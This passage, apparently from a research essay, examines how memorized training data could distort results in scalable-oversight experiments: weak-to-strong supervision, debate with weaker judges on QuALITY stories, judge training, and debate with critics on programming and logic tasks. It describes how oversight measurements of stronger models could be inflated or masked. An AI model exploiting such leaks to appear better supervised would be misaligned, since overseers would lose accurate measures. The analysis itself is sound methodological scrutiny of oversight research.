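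Shared pretraining also makes the original weak-to-strong results hard to extrapolate, because it could bias them in either direction. All the models in the GPT-4 family had the same pretraining dataset, so supervisor and student probably shared more mistakes than unrelated models would, which should reduce the student's gains. But that dataset probably also included human discussions of very similar questions. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made the students' knowledge artificially easy to draw out, compared with skills that no one has written down.

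They tried to avoid that second problem with an experiment on images. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled pictures for two models that had been pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%, and the students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labels for the task in pretraining, at least in image classification.

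### Debates in which the judge should not know the answer

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. A judge that couldn't find the flaw in a wrong answer on its own might still recognize it when an opponent points it out.

Many debate experiments hide a text from the judge so that the debaters know more than the judge does. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories from a reading test called QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotes that a program checked against the text. The stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so a judge model could easily have been pretrained on them.

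To check whether the judge had memorized the material, the researchers tested a "naive" judge that received only the question and two possible answers. It scored 48%, about chance. The language-model judge scored 76% with a debate and 92.5% with the full story. People who had only the question and answers scored 60%, presumably because some wrong answers sounded implausible, so a naive score somewhat above 50% would not have proved memorization.

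The naive test rules out a judge that can recall the answer from the question alone, but not one that remembers the story only after a debater quotes from it. These two kinds of leak have opposite effects on the measured benefit of debate. In the next table, a judge with no memory of the stories would reach 70% accuracy with debate, and each leak gives the judge the answer to a fifth of the questions.

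| What the judge remembers | Question only | Debate | Full story | Gain from debate | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% | 92.5% | 20 points | 47% |
| Answers, from the question alone | 60% | 76% | 94% | 16 points | 47% |
| Answers, once it reads quotes | 50% | 76% | 94% | 26 points | 59% |

Here the gap recovered is the gain from debate as a share of the gain from reading the whole story. If the question alone triggers the judge's memory of the story, debate looks less useful than it is, but the share stays the same because memory helps in every condition. If it takes quotes to trigger that memory, the naive test shows no sign of memorization, and the measured gain from debate includes what the judge already knew.

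The consultancy baseline provides some evidence against the second kind of leak. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and it can also quote the story. The judge scored only 54%. If it trusted its memory when it remembered the answer and guessed otherwise, that score implies it remembered the answers to about 8% of the questions. This estimate is loose, because a judge may defer to a confident consultant even when it remembers a different answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before they trained it as a judge.

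Training the judge is another way test data can leak. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates about QuALITY stories. They then removed every test question about a story used in those debates, which left 433 questions. Removing whole stories was right, because a debate about one question can reveal plot details that help answer others. This filter doesn't remove any stories that GPT-4-Turbo had read in pretraining.

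The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the debaters trained to win. The judge's existing memories of the stories can't explain the gain on their own, because the judge and the questions stayed the same. But the trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, which may have triggered more memories. The simpler explanation is that more quotes gave the judge more evidence. Testing the judge on stories written after its training would distinguish the two explanations.

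The filter also applied only to the test. During training, the judge rewarded the debaters on 1,252 questions from QuALITY's training set, and it had already learned from earlier debates, some of which used questions from the same set. Some of its rewards may therefore have been in-sample labels. Khan and colleagues used only about 200 questions with human judges, so the overlap with their study was probably small.

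### When the judge can see the whole task

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and science questions with no hidden text. Judges did better with debate than without help on tasks with a hidden article, but debate gave them little or no advantage on the others.

The judge's memory of its training data could account for some of the difference. Several of the tasks, such as MMLU and TruthfulQA, are public tests whose answers may have been in that data, and a judge that already knows the answer gains nothing from a debate. Kenton and colleagues note that judges may not need the article to answer the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), results on BoolQ stayed mostly flat as debaters and judges became more capable, as we'd expect if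 the judges could answer the questions anyway. But a debate may also be less useful when the judge can already see everything.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate clearly helped on some tasks where a weaker model judges a stronger one. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, the judge received input only from the model that wrote the solution. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

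| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 14.0 points |

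Debate helped the judge that could solve the most problems and the two that could solve the fewest. This is evidence against the idea that the judges' own knowledge hid the benefit, because debate should then have helped least where the judge could solve the most problems. Elasky and colleagues offer a better explanation, that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This is still a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of models.

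In this design, a leak to the critic would be more misleading than a leak to the judge. The programming problems come from a public collection, and a critic that had memorized a solution could easily catch a wrong one. The judge would then benefit from the critic's memory, which would look like a benefit of debate. The critic would have no such advantage on a problem that nobody has solved before. Repeating the test on problems published after the critic's training would show how much of the 14-point gain depends on memorization.
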